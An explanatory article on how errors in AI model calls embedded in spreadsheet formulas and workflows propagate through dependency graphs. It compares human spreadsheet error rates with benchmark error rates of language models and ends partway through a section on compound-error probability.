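# How errors spread when many small AI model calls feed one another

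## Model calls inside formulas and the graph that connects them

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces text in reply. Most people use one in a chat window, where they read each answer before doing anything with it. Software makers have also put these models inside spreadsheet formulas, database queries and automated workflows. There, the answer goes into a cell or a column, and other formulas use it without anyone having to read it first. Some of those formulas send it to a model again.

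An *embedded model call* is a short request to an AI model, sent from inside a formula, query or workflow step, whose answer other steps use. Some answers are wrong. Whether an error grows or fades on its way to the final result depends heavily on which steps feed which. This is easiest to see in a spreadsheet, because the program records which cells feed which.

### How a spreadsheet recalculates

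A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Each cell has an address, such as B5 for column B and row 5, and holds either a typed value or a formula. A formula starts with an equals sign and can refer to other cells by address. If D10 contains `=B5`, it shows B5's value. Microsoft's *Display the relationships between formulas and cells* calls B5 a *precedent* of D10, and D10 a *dependent* of B5.

When someone changes a cell, every cell that depends on it, directly or indirectly, needs a new value. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* describes three stages. Excel first builds a dependency tree, which records which cells depend on which others. From the tree it makes a calculation chain, which lists the formula cells in the order of calculation. It then calculates the cells, moving a formula further down the chain if it needs a cell that has not yet been calculated. Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain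 Metadata* notes that several orders can be valid for the same workbook, because order matters only when one cell depends on another.

When a cell changes, Excel recalculates only the formulas that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Suppose B1 depends on A1, and C1 depends on B1. When a user types a new value into A1, Excel marks B1 and C1 as "dirty" and recalculates B1, then C1.

All of this requires that no cell depend on itself. If A1 contains `=B1+1` and B1 contains `=A1+1`, neither can be calculated first. Excel warns the user about such a circular reference and may show a 0 in the cell. Some financial and engineering models need loops, so Excel lets the user switch on repeated calculation. By default, it stops after 100 rounds or once the values change by less than 0.001, according to Microsoft's *Remove or allow a circular reference in Excel*. Writing out each round separately removes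 the loop, because A1 in round two uses B1 from round one, and so on.

The resulting map is the *dependency graph*, and each cell, call or step in it is a *node*. An error in one cell can reach only that cell's direct and indirect dependents. If someone corrected the error, Excel would mark exactly these cells as dirty.

### A model inside a cell

In August 2025 Microsoft released a preview of COPILOT, an Excel function that calls a model from a cell. The user writes pieces of a prompt, with references to cells in between. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* has this example:

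`=COPILOT("Classify", B1:B10, "into one of the following categories", A1:A4)`

Excel's COPILOT function replaces the cell references in its prompt with the cells' contents, joins everything into one text and sends it to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025 that runs on Microsoft's servers. It sends nothing else from the workbook. The reply can fill a block of cells. In *You can now bring AI to your formulas with COPILOT function in Excel*, Pidgeon presented the function as part of the calculation engine. It worked inside ordinary functions such as IF and SWITCH, and its prompt could include the results of other formulas, so one COPILOT call could feed another with no person in between.

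Google Sheets has a similar function, AI, which takes a prompt in quotation marks and, optionally, a range of cells. Google suggests it for jobs like sorting customer inquiries into compliments, exchange requests and return requests. It differs from Excel's function in two ways. First, a user cannot put AI inside another formula, so `=IF(AI(...), ...)` does not work. An IF in the next cell can still refer to the cell that holds the answer, which creates a chain across two cells. Second, the function runs only when the user selects the cells and clicks a button, for at most 350 cells at a time, and the user must click again to refresh the answers.

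Microsoft told users to do numerical calculations with ordinary formulas such as SUM, and not to use COPILOT for financial reporting, legal documents or other high-stakes work. The function never left preview. A roadmap entry, Microsoft's *Excel* (2025), still listed general release for December 2026 when the company updated it in February. In August, Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) announced that the function would be withdrawn on 14 September 2026 and recommended the Copilot side pane, a chat panel beside the sheet. Microsoft said it was doing this to streamline the product, but Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* criticised that explanation for giving little detail. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* guesses that the reasons were cost, legal risk and security.

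Office Watch has a better argument when it objects that a side pane cannot replace a formula. A formula stays in the workbook and recalculates when its inputs change, while a person has to read a chat answer, judge it and paste it in. This is less convenient, but it restores a human check that the function had removed.

Model calls inside formulas are still available after the end of COPILOT. Add-ins such as GPT for Excel offer a `=GPT()` function. Office Watch describes Google's AI function as still in testing, but Google's *Fill with Gemini in Sheets now available in 11 additional languages* (2026) lists availability on ordinary paid business plans. With Fill with Gemini, a user can run the AI function down a column by dragging, without writing a formula. *Anthropic takes on Google and Microsoft with Claude Sheets* (Bonifacic, November 2026) reports a new spreadsheet competitor from Anthropic,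 the maker of the Claude models.

Model calls are also used outside spreadsheets. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions (General availability)* (2025) and Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* describe functions that classify or filter table rows from within SQL, the standard language for database queries. In an agent workflow, a program puts the output of one model call into the prompt of the next. For example, one call summarises an email, another decides which department should handle it, and a third drafts the reply. These systems also have dependency graphs, though often nobody has drawn them.

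### The example workbook

An imaginary company has 1,000 customer complaints, each asking for money. It wants to know how much money to hold in reserve to pay the claims. Someone builds the following in Google Sheets.

| Cells | Node | Content | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 to D1001 | complaints | the text of each complaint | none |
| E2 to E1001 | call A | the sum claimed, in pounds | the complaint in the same row |
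| F2 to F1001 | call B | "valid" or "not valid" | the complaint in the same row |
| H1 | ordinary formula | the total of the valid claims | all of columns E and F |
| H2 | call C | the recommended reserve | H1 |

Call A in the first row might be `=AI("Give the sum claimed, as a number only.", D2)`, and call B has the same form with a different prompt. Neither uses the other's answer. H1 contains `=SUMIF(F2:F1001, "valid", E2:E1001)`, which adds up the amounts in column E for the rows where column F contains exactly the word "valid". The sheet therefore has 2,001 model calls and one ordinary arithmetic formula. Suppose 600 of the complaints really are valid and the average claim among them is £200, so the correct total is £120,000.

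Most of this design follows the vendors' advice. Calls A and B handle short texts, which Microsoft and Google both recommend their functions for, and SUMIF does the adding. Call C is harder to defend because a reserve is a figure for the accounts, and Microsoft's warning about financial reporting clearly covers it. People will probably build such cells anyway, since the formula is one line long.

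### Stale answers and changed answers

A customer writes to correct complaint 17, asking for £300 instead of the £200 in her first letter. Somebody edits the text in D18, but in Google Sheets, E18 still shows 200. As Google (2025) explained at the launch, the cell enters an "out-of-sync" state and keeps its previous output until someone refreshes it by hand. After the refresh, the total in H1 updates immediately because it is an ordinary formula, but the reserve in H2 is still based on the old total.

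The out-of-sync state at least gives the user something to notice, but Google warns that no reminder to refresh appears when a formula joins a cell reference into the prompt itself. Call C could naturally be written this way, as `=AI("Recommend a reserve for claims of "&H1)`. If H1 then changed, the user would have to work out unaided that the answer in H2 was out of date.

Ordinary formulas can also go stale. Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel* describes a manual mode in which formulas don't recalculate until the user presses F9. But F9 recalculates the formulas in every open workbook in the right order, whereas the user of the example workbook has to keep track of the order. Refreshing calls A and B takes six batches at 350 cells each, and the user should refresh call C only after all six. After five batches, H1 already shows a total that mixes new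 and old answers, and nothing stops the user from refreshing H2 then.

COPILOT had the opposite weakness. It reran by itself when the data changed, which Pidgeon advertised as keeping every analysis current. Microsoft also cautioned that COPILOT's results might change over time "even with the same arguments", partly because the company planned to replace the underlying model. Excel recalculates only dirty cells, on the assumption that a formula with unchanged inputs would give the same value again. It makes an exception for what Microsoft calls volatile functions, such as NOW and RANDBETWEEN (a random whole number), which it reruns at every recalculation. People expect the results of those functions to change, but few expect the same of a label.

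Suppose a single COPILOT formula classifies ten complaints, and someone fixes a typo in one of them. The edit makes the formula dirty, so Excel sends all ten complaints to the model again, and the model also relabels the nine that didn't change. Most of those nine labels will probably stay the same, but a borderline one may flip, and nobody has a reason to check it because nobody edited that complaint.

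Answers that can change from run to run are also harder to check. If an auditor reruns call C and gets a different reserve, the difference alone does not show that the first reserve was wrong. Microsoft's remedy was to copy the results and paste them back as plain values. This keeps the results from changing when the sheet is recalculated, but it also disconnects them from their inputs, so a pasted label stays the same even when the complaint behind it changes.

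### Errors that raise no alarm

An *originating error* is an error at a node whose inputs were correct. If complaint 42 is a valid claim for £200 and call B labels it "not valid", the error originates in F43, because the complaint itself was correct. An *inherited error* is a wrong value at a node that did its own work correctly on a wrong input. SUMIF correctly adds the remaining valid claims to get £119,800, and call C recommends a reasonable reserve for that total. Both values are inherited errors, and the proper way to repair them is to correct F43. A total does not determine one right reserve, so call C's work can fairly be judged correct if a competent accountant would accept its figure for that total. A stale cell counts as an originating error because its input is correct but its value no longer fits that input.

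The number of wrong cells is a poor guide to the size of the error in the result. The wrong label on complaint 42 lowers the total by about 0.17%. If instead call A returned £12,000 for a valid claim of £1,200, that one wrong cell would raise the total by £10,800, or 9%.

Either slip would produce a *silent error*, a wrong value that looks valid and raises no error message. COPILOT's error messages covered only failed requests and had nothing to do with whether an answer was true. #CONNECT meant that the user had gone over the limit of 100 calls in ten minutes or that the server had not responded, #VALUE that the prompt was too large or otherwise unusable, and #BLOCKED that there was no licence or that the workbook was confidential. The improvements to error flags in Sheets that Google (2026) announced in April also concern faults that a program can test for by rule, such as broken web addresses.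 Excel can draw arrows between precedents and dependents, red from cells that cause errors and blue from the rest, so the arrow from a cell like F43 would be blue.

No rule of that type can catch the wrong label, because "Not valid" is one of the two permitted entries, spelled correctly and in the right column. It is wrong only because it doesn't fit the complaint in D43, so checking it means reading and judging the complaint, which was call B's whole task. An amount of £12,000 might stand out in a column of amounts in the hundreds, but the wrong label is identical to about 400 others.

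The accountants' institute ICAEW found a mild case when it tried COPILOT on lists of states. For Australia, the function returned the Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory along with the states. Both are real parts of Australia, so only a reader who already knew the answer would notice the mistake. Microsoft attached the caution "AI-generated content may be incorrect" to the function, but Office Watch notes that it appeared with every call, whether the answer was right or wrong. The caution therefore could not help anyone decide which cell to check.

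Ordinary formulas can hide a visible error. If call A fails on a valid claim, SUMIF passes the error on and H1 displays it. If call B fails, F43 contains an error message instead of "valid", so SUMIF skips the row and H1 shows a normal-looking total that is £200 too low. The same happens if call B returns "valid claim" instead of "valid", or if call A returns "200 pounds", which the spreadsheet treats as text and leaves out of the sum.

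Labels can also end up in the wrong rows. Pidgeon acknowledged that COPILOT sometimes omitted rows when it returned a long list. If a single call had labelled all 1,000 complaints and skipped number 300, every later label would have moved up one row. Seven hundred complaints would then carry the label meant for the next complaint, and the only visible sign would be an empty cell at the bottom of the column.

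## How often people and models get a single cell wrong

The wrong label in F43 looks like any other label, so only someone who knows the right answer for each cell can count such errors. Researchers have done this with people's spreadsheets since the 1980s. Their figures suggest an ordinary human error rate and show how much that rate depends on what the researchers counted and how long they looked.

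### People building spreadsheets in experiments

In a typical experiment, participants get a word problem with one right solution and build a small spreadsheet for it. The experimenter compares each spreadsheet with the solution, so in principle no error escapes the count. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averaged 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone. Their *cell error rate*, the share of cells that contain an originating error, was 3.9%. Panko set this beside error rates from industrial software:

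| Source of the errors | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 laboratory studies of spreadsheet building | cell | 3.9% |
| AT&T, 2.5 million lines over eight releases | line of code | 3.7% |
| Cisco Systems, 2,500 inspections | line of code | 3.2% |
| National Software Quality Experiment | line of code | 2.0% |
| More than 6,000 other industrial inspections | line of code | 1.9% |

On these figures, spreadsheet users are not unusually careless. Panko puts the normal human error rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial mental work such as writing, calculating and programming. The spreadsheet figure is the highest in the table, but the real gap is probably smaller, because code inspectors miss some errors and the experimenters should have caught every spreadsheet error.

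The average covers very different experiments. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists error rates from 1% to 21%. The 21% comes from Olson and Nilsen, who counted errors before participants could correct them. Janvrin and Morrison found 7% to 17%, but they looked only at cells that link one sheet to another. Three groups near the bottom of the list did a deliberately easy task about the cost of building walls. Among them, undergraduates got 2.2% of the cells wrong, and business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience got 1.1% wrong.

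Panko reports that this difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. His 2016 review of other research on experience also found about half the error rate among experienced people. Working together seems to help more. In a different experiment, people working alone got 4.6% of cells wrong, and groups of three got 1.0% wrong.

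People underestimate how likely they are to make spreadsheet errors. Panko and Featherman asked participants how likely it was that they had made an error somewhere in their spreadsheet. The median answer was 10%, but 86% of participants had made one.

### What counts as one error

Nearly all of these researchers count only originating errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) call this the "original sin" method in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*. By this count, the wrong label in F43 is one error in the example workbook's 2,002 cells. Counting the inherited errors in H1 and H2 would bring the total to three, and would make a spreadsheet with long chains of formulas look worse than one with short chains even if their builders had made the same mistakes.

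When a faulty formula is copied, the error rate also depends on whether researchers count the mistake once or in every affected cell. Aurigemma and Panko had participants build a two-year income statement and counted a mistake once if someone made it in both years. Other researchers count every affected cell. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) reports errors in 3.03% of the non-empty cells of 78 worksheets. Those 1,832 wrong cells came from 109 kinds of error, and 16 of those kinds, all fixed numbers where a formula should have been, accounted for 1,222 of the cells. Counting each kind once would lower the rate to about 0.2%.

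Anyone who counts model errors also has to choose whether to count a repeated mistake once or once for every row it affects. Suppose the company refunds only purchases from the last 30 days, and the person who wrote the prompt for call B forgot to mention it. The label is then wrong in perhaps a hundred rows. The company can use the first count to see how many repairs it needs and the second to see how many complaints it has misjudged, but one workbook's count of mistakes isn't comparable with another's count of wrong rows.

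### Spreadsheets that organisations were using

Experiments use small spreadsheets with no practical use, but there are two well-known figures for working spreadsheets. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) cite their earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets, where they found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells. In Panko's 2016 table of 85 intensively inspected spreadsheets, 94% contained errors.

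These figures are compatible because one is a share of cells and the other a share of spreadsheets. A spreadsheet with several hundred formulas will probably contain an error even if each formula has only a 1% chance of being wrong. Two differences still need explaining. The audit found a much lower error rate than the 3.9% in the experiments, and other audits found errors in far fewer than 94% of spreadsheets. Panko's table from 2000 covers 367 audited spreadsheets, only 24% of which had errors.

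Much of the variation in these rates comes from how each study defined an error. Of those 367 spreadsheets, 273 came from one audit by the British tax authority, which reported only errors large enough to demand extra tax and found them in 11% of cases. The accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if it was off by at least 5%, and still found 91% of its 23 spreadsheets wrong. Powell and his colleagues got a range from 0.8% to 1.8% because they counted errors in the same 50 spreadsheets in more than one way. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that in the 78 worksheets with a 3.03% error rate, only 241 of the 1,832 error cells were quantitative errors, which make a number wrong. The rest were risky practices that might cause trouble later. Counting only the quantitative errors gives a rate of about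 0.4%.

The Powell team's auditors also spent an average of only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, while most of Panko's 85 inspections were commercial audits that took several days per spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko think the Powell team worked too fast, because software inspectors miss many more errors above 100 to 200 lines an hour. According to *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), the auditors were students and recent graduates with about ten hours of training. They could not ask the developers what a formula was for, and they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula as correct when they could not be sure it was wrong. All of this lowers the measured error rate. But people had been using these spreadsheets for some time and had presumably corrected some errors already, so part of the difference from the experiments may be real.

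Thirty of Panko's 85 spreadsheets came from Lawrence and Lee, who reported on a consulting firm's audits of project finance models. In their critical review, Powell and colleagues strongly object to using these because the auditors saw the first version of each model, which clients revised six times on average before it was complete. Also, the reported rate of 6.9% of formulas refers to "issues" that the auditors raised with the developers, which need not be errors.

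The Powell team's study of 25 further spreadsheets gives a rough idea of how many issues are errors, because this time the researchers went through every issue with the person who had built the spreadsheet. Of 381 issues, 117 (31%) were errors. If the same share held for Lawrence and Lee's models, their 6.9% issue rate would mean an error rate of about 2%. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, including all five from a small consulting company whose work the auditors admired. The other 64% had errors, well below 94%. But the developers had volunteered, and the researchers had asked them for spreadsheets they understood well, so this sample is probably better than average.

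Powell and colleagues conclude in their review that the evidence does not support any reliable average error rate. This seems right for an exact number, but a rough range can be estimated. Auditors working quickly find errors in about 1% or 2% of finished formulas, and the true rate is higher because they miss some. For newly written formulas, 2% to 5% is a reasonable expectation.

### Logic, mechanical and omission errors

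Panko and Halverson divided errors that produce wrong numbers into three types. A *mechanical error* is a slip, such as typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. A *logic error* is a wrong method, or a correct method written incorrectly in the formula. An *omission error* leaves out something that belongs in the model. Someone writing H1 in the example workbook could end the range one row too early (mechanical), add up all the claims instead of only the valid ones (logic), or forget that the company has already paid some of them (omission).

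In one experiment, Panko and Halverson found that 45% of errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical errors and 31% were omissions. In the wall-building task, the shares were 44%, 3% and 53%. Panko attributes the many omissions in that task to its wording. A single passage mentioned crews of two who worked three eight-hour days, and many participants forgot to multiply by one of these numbers. So the shares depend on the task. Mechanical errors were a minority in both experiments, and mistyped numbers, which are probably what most people imagine when they hear of a spreadsheet error, were quite rare.

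Aurigemma and Panko's income statements fit this pattern. In 84% of the errors, the builder had a wrong plan before typing, and in the rest the builder carried out a right plan badly. Often nothing in the sheet shows that the plan was wrong, because the formula does exactly what its author intended.

Auditors of finished spreadsheets cannot use such categories reliably because they rarely know whether whoever wrote a wrong formula was careless or misunderstood the problem. The Powell team therefore sorted errors by what an auditor can see, such as a reference to the wrong cell or a formula that depends on a blank one. They admit that checking the data in most of the spreadsheets was impractical, so their error rate covers formulas and is of little use for judging typed-in values.

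People write the prompts for the model calls in a spreadsheet, and a prompt can contain the same types of error as a formula. The forgotten 30-day rule is an omission. Asking call A for the price of the product when the customer is claiming only half of it would be a logic error. In both cases, the cell would be wrong even if the model followed the prompt perfectly.

### Edits that break a correct formula

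A formula can also be right on the day someone writes it and become wrong later. Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, gave people spreadsheets to edit and watched what happened to the formulas. Twelve participants used Google Sheets. Another 13 used Kale, a prototype that does not allow formulas to refer to arbitrary blocks of cells. The researchers had chosen five operations that they suspected of causing errors, and these are the results for Google Sheets:

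| Operation | Participants whose final spreadsheet had the error |
|---|---|
| Adding rows or columns next to a range that a formula uses | 50%, 58% and 83% in three separate tests |
| Sorting rows that a formula refers to | 56% |
| Moving rows at the edge of a range | 30% |
| Sorting rows that contain named cells | 78% |
| Copying a formula whose references shift with it | 0% |

The 83% comes from a task using a teacher's gradebook. A formula averaged the existing project columns, and participants had to insert a column of marks for a new project beside them. Google Sheets did not extend the formula to the new column, and 10 of the 12 participants left the averages as they were. In another task, participants had to add rows at both ends of a table. Four people noticed that the formula no longer covered every row but fixed only one end of the range.

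This could easily happen to the example workbook. When complaint 1,001 arrives, somebody enters it in row 1002 and fills in calls A and B. H1 still adds up rows 2 to 1001, so it leaves out the new claim. Three participants avoided this type of error by referring to whole columns, and `=SUMIF(F:F, "valid", E:E)` does the same here.

The samples are very small. The 56%, for instance, is five people out of nine, because the researchers excluded participants whose other mistakes kept them from encountering the problem. Kale did better in most tests and eliminated the error in four of the seven, but in the gradebook test 11 of its 13 users also left the averages wrong.

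The Kale figures that Coblenz and colleagues report, 30% to 83%, are about 8 to 21 times Panko's 3.9%, so their description of the difference as orders of magnitude is too strong. More importantly, the figures measure different things. Panko's is the share of all cells that are wrong, while the Kale figures are the chance of an error once a person is in a situation the researchers designed to cause it. Converting one to the other would require knowing how often people insert a row at the edge of a range in ordinary work, which Coblenz and colleagues acknowledge still needs measuring.

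### What 121 public failures can and cannot show

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) keeps a public list of spreadsheet disasters. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) cleaned up the list, added recent cases and sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 into twelve categories. The three largest were errors of formula or logic (35 incidents), wrong data entry (19) and mistakes in moving or rearranging data (17). These ordinary errors make up 71 of the 121 cases and occur in every period. In 1995, for example, an accountant for the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign, and in 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced a loss caused by one wrong date.

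The collection shows that professionals in large institutions have been missing simple errors for thirty years. It also includes twelve cases of a type of failure that the experiments leave out, in which a spreadsheet with correct numbers did harm because the sender had not noticed that it contained hidden rows, hidden sheets or other retained data.

The list of incidents cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets had no incident. Thorne and Collins also point out that the list omits errors caught in time and disasters that nobody traced to a spreadsheet. These omissions probably distort the mix of causes too. Typing mistakes make up 16% of the incidents even though they are rare in experiments. Perhaps they do more damage, but they may also be reported more often, because a journalist can explain a missing minus sign much more easily than a questionable assumption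 in a model.

The list is also unreliable for judging trends over time. It has 42 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and only 16 from 1995 to 2009, but 28 of the catalogued cases came from a special search that Thorne and Collins made for mid-2024 to 2026. They did not search the earlier years again in the same way. Eight of the twelve hidden-data cases are from the latest period, which may be a real increase or may partly be because public bodies now report data breaches more often.

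### Models answering short questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models fail at tasks that people find easy. Its 544 short questions cover tasks such as counting objects, sorting a list, following a format instruction or reading a sign in a photograph. The models answered each question in one reply, without a search engine or calculator, as a basic embedded model call does. The questions come in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group share a task but differ in details such as names or the order of clauses.

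The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. The one-try score is simply the share of correct answers. They also calculated how often a model would be right every time if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times, which makes sixteen answers. For a question with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

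where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group. This is a harsh measure. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has a one-try score of 83% on it, but its chance of four correct answers is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models were right in 96% to 98% of single tries. For all sixteen answers, their average was 86%. The smaller, cheaper models did much worse:

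| Model | One try | All sixteen correct | All sixteen correct, arithmetic and rule-following only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, small) | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, small) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google, small) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% |

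If errors were random, a model with a one-try score of 97% would get sixteen answers in a row right about 60% of the time. The best models did so 86% of the time because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A user who reruns a cell may therefore see some wrong answers change and others stay the same.

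Calls A and B process each complaint once, so the one-try score gives the number of wrong cells to expect. The stricter score matters when the user refreshes the column every week and relies on the answers being right each time.

The test's questions are not a sample of everyday work, so its error rates could be too high or too low for the example workbook. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that models fail, so they kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had got it wrong at least once. This makes the error rates too high for ordinary questions. More than half of the questions include an image, and visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers. The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers, of which about 1,500 were not visual mistakes. Even if all of these were on text-only questions, the average error rate on text would be about 6%, which is a rough upper limit.

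But the researchers threw out questions whose answers were open to dispute, and real complaints include such cases. A customer who opened the box but "hardly used" the product may or may not have a valid claim, and a model will probably make more errors on cases like this than on questions with clear answers.

The scores in the table also come from models at the highest reasoning setting tested, where a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all sixteen answers right in 44.7% of groups at its high setting but in only 8.0% with reasoning off. A low setting recovered 78% of the difference. On arithmetic and rule-following questions, the much stronger Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% at its high setting to 55.1% at its low one. Someone who fills a thousand cells has an obvious reason to choose a small model and a low setting, so the best model's error rate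 at its highest setting may be a poor guide to the errors in that person's spreadsheet.

### The forms a wrong answer takes

Kelly and colleagues recorded 5,823 failed tries. The model gave a wrong answer in 95% of them, refused to answer in 3%, and reached the length limit before answering in 2%. A refusal or a cut-off reply would look odd in a column of amounts, but most wrong answers would not. In 40% of the cases they examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

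Wrong labels, invented values, omissions and format faults in a spreadsheet need different remedies, so it helps to separate them. A wrong label like the one in F43 can occur when a model answers a familiar version of a question and misses a changed detail, as happened in the test. For example, call B might label a complaint "valid" because it resembles many other refund requests, even though the customer says in the last line that the shop has already paid.

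An invented value has no basis in the input. Every complaint in the example workbook asks for money, but some customers will write "I want my money back" without naming a sum. Call A asks for "the sum claimed, as a number only", so a model that follows the instruction has to make up a number. Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem: models sometimes accepted a false premise in the question. They group this with the familiar-question errors, and the two together account for 8% of wrong answers. In Call A, the false premise is that every complaint names a sum, and the prompt's author could remove it by allowing the answer "none stated".

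An omission can be a whole row, as Pidgeon described in long COPILOT lists, or a small part of one answer. If a customer claims £150 for a coat and £50 for delivery, and call A returns only 150, the error is harder to spot than an invented figure because 150 does appear in the complaint.

A format fault is a right answer in a form that the next formula cannot use, like the "200 pounds" that SUMIF leaves out of the total. Benchmarks usually count such answers as correct. Kelly and colleagues, for example, had a judge model compare each reply with the reference answer, under rules about which numbers and units count as equivalent. That is sensible for measuring what models can do, but it means the share of unusable cells in a workbook can be higher than a benchmark's error rate suggests.

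The judge model can be wrong too. When the researchers had another model review the answers the judge had marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. They describe no similar review of the answers the judge accepted, so some errors may have gone uncounted.

Models slipped 132 times while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 of those slips came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer. A reader in a chat window could notice the contradiction, but if the prompt for a cell asks only for a number, the user sees only the wrong number. Such a prompt also removes any hedging, which Anthropic's models included in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so nobody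 can tell from these figures whether hedging would be a useful warning.

### When human and model rates are comparable

Panko's 3.9% is not directly comparable with the 2% to 4% of single tries that the best models got wrong. The participants in Panko's studies were turning word problems into formulas, while calls A and B read letters and pull out facts. In the example workbook, only the person who wrote H1 did the kind of work that Panko's figure describes. The proper comparison for call B is a clerk who reads and labels the same 1,000 complaints, but the spreadsheet studies didn't test that task.

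A fair comparison also has to measure people and models at the same stage of the work. Panko's participants could check and correct their spreadsheets before anyone counted the errors, whereas a model's answer goes straight into the cell. Olson and Nilsen's 21% includes mistakes that people would have corrected a moment later, so in this respect it is more comparable to the error rate of a raw model call than Panko's 3.9% is.

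An error rate per cell is also different from an error rate per task. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 256 questions about simulated companies' databases. To answer one question, an agent may have to find the right table among outdated copies, look up a business rule in a memo and write a query. The best agents matched the reference solution in up to 94% of runs, after the researchers allowed for differences in format, so at least 6% of whole tasks failed. If each task took ten steps and any slip ruined it, the error rate per step would be only about 0.6%. Comparing the 6% with Panko's 3.9% per cell therefore doesn't show that the agents are less accurate than people.

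*Humanity's First Exam* compares people and models on the same questions. Four people answered one question from each of the 136 groups, using only pen and paper and usually taking about a minute per question. They were right 90.8% of the time. The 18 models averaged about 90% on the same questions, and the best models were clearly more accurate than the people. However, the researchers had chosen questions that made models fail, then dropped any that fewer than three of the four people solved. The first step makes models look worse and the second makes people look better, so the models' advantage would probably be larger on unselected questions of this kind.

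People and models also fail at different things, which the averages don't show. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the types that were hard for people tended to be easy for models. Models did worst at counting objects and reading text in pictures, while people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. A clerk might well beat a model at handling complaints sent as photographs of handwritten letters, even if the model is better at applying the refund rules.

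People made some of the same kinds of errors, though. Three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about one that never existed. Three out of four also left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

For the example workbook, 3% is a reasonable working assumption for the error rate of calls A and B. The best models had an error rate close to this in one try on selected questions, and a small model at a low setting could easily have one several times higher. At 3%, column E contains about 30 wrong amounts and column F about 30 wrong labels.

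## How a wrong cell reaches the final result

At an error rate of 3%, columns E and F of the example workbook contain about 60 wrong answers. But the company bases its decision on the total in H1 and the reserve in H2. A wrong answer can leave both unchanged, shift them slightly or make them useless. The simplest calculation ignores these differences and gives only the probability that at least one answer is wrong.

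### The chance of at least one error

Suppose every cell has the same probability *p* of containing an originating error, so it is right with probability 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, meaning that an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, two cells are both right with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* cells are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error among the *n* cells on which a result depends is therefore

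*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, applied this formula to spreadsheets and credited it to Lorge and Solomon, who published it in 1955. It gives these results:

| Cells the result depends on | *p* = 1% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 25 | 22% | 40% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 98% |

The last column uses the average error rate from the laboratory studies. This calculation doesn't depend on how the cells are arranged, so Panko treats one chain of 100 cells the same as ten chains of ten cells.

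At an error rate of 1% per cell, the formula gives a 10% chance of an error in a chain of ten cells and an 18% chance in a chain of twenty. *Hitting the Wall* overstates the risk in one place, where Panko writes that this rate makes an error almost certain in chains of that length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, at the same rate, an error becomes more likely than not at the 69th step.

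H1 depends on 2,000 model calls. Even at *p* = 2%, the chance that all of them are right is about three in a billion billion, so for a workbook like this the formula is useful only for showing that there are errors. It also rests on three assumptions, none of them quite true: errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, every error affects the result, and no later step corrects an error.

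### Errors that cluster

Panko's wall-building task supports the assumption that errors are independent. Seventy-two students each built the same 25-cell model and made 30 errors in 1,800 cells, a rate of 1.7%. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 35% of the models would contain an error, and 38% did. Since the 1.7% comes from the same 72 models, the agreement shows only that the errors were spread among the students roughly as expected by chance.

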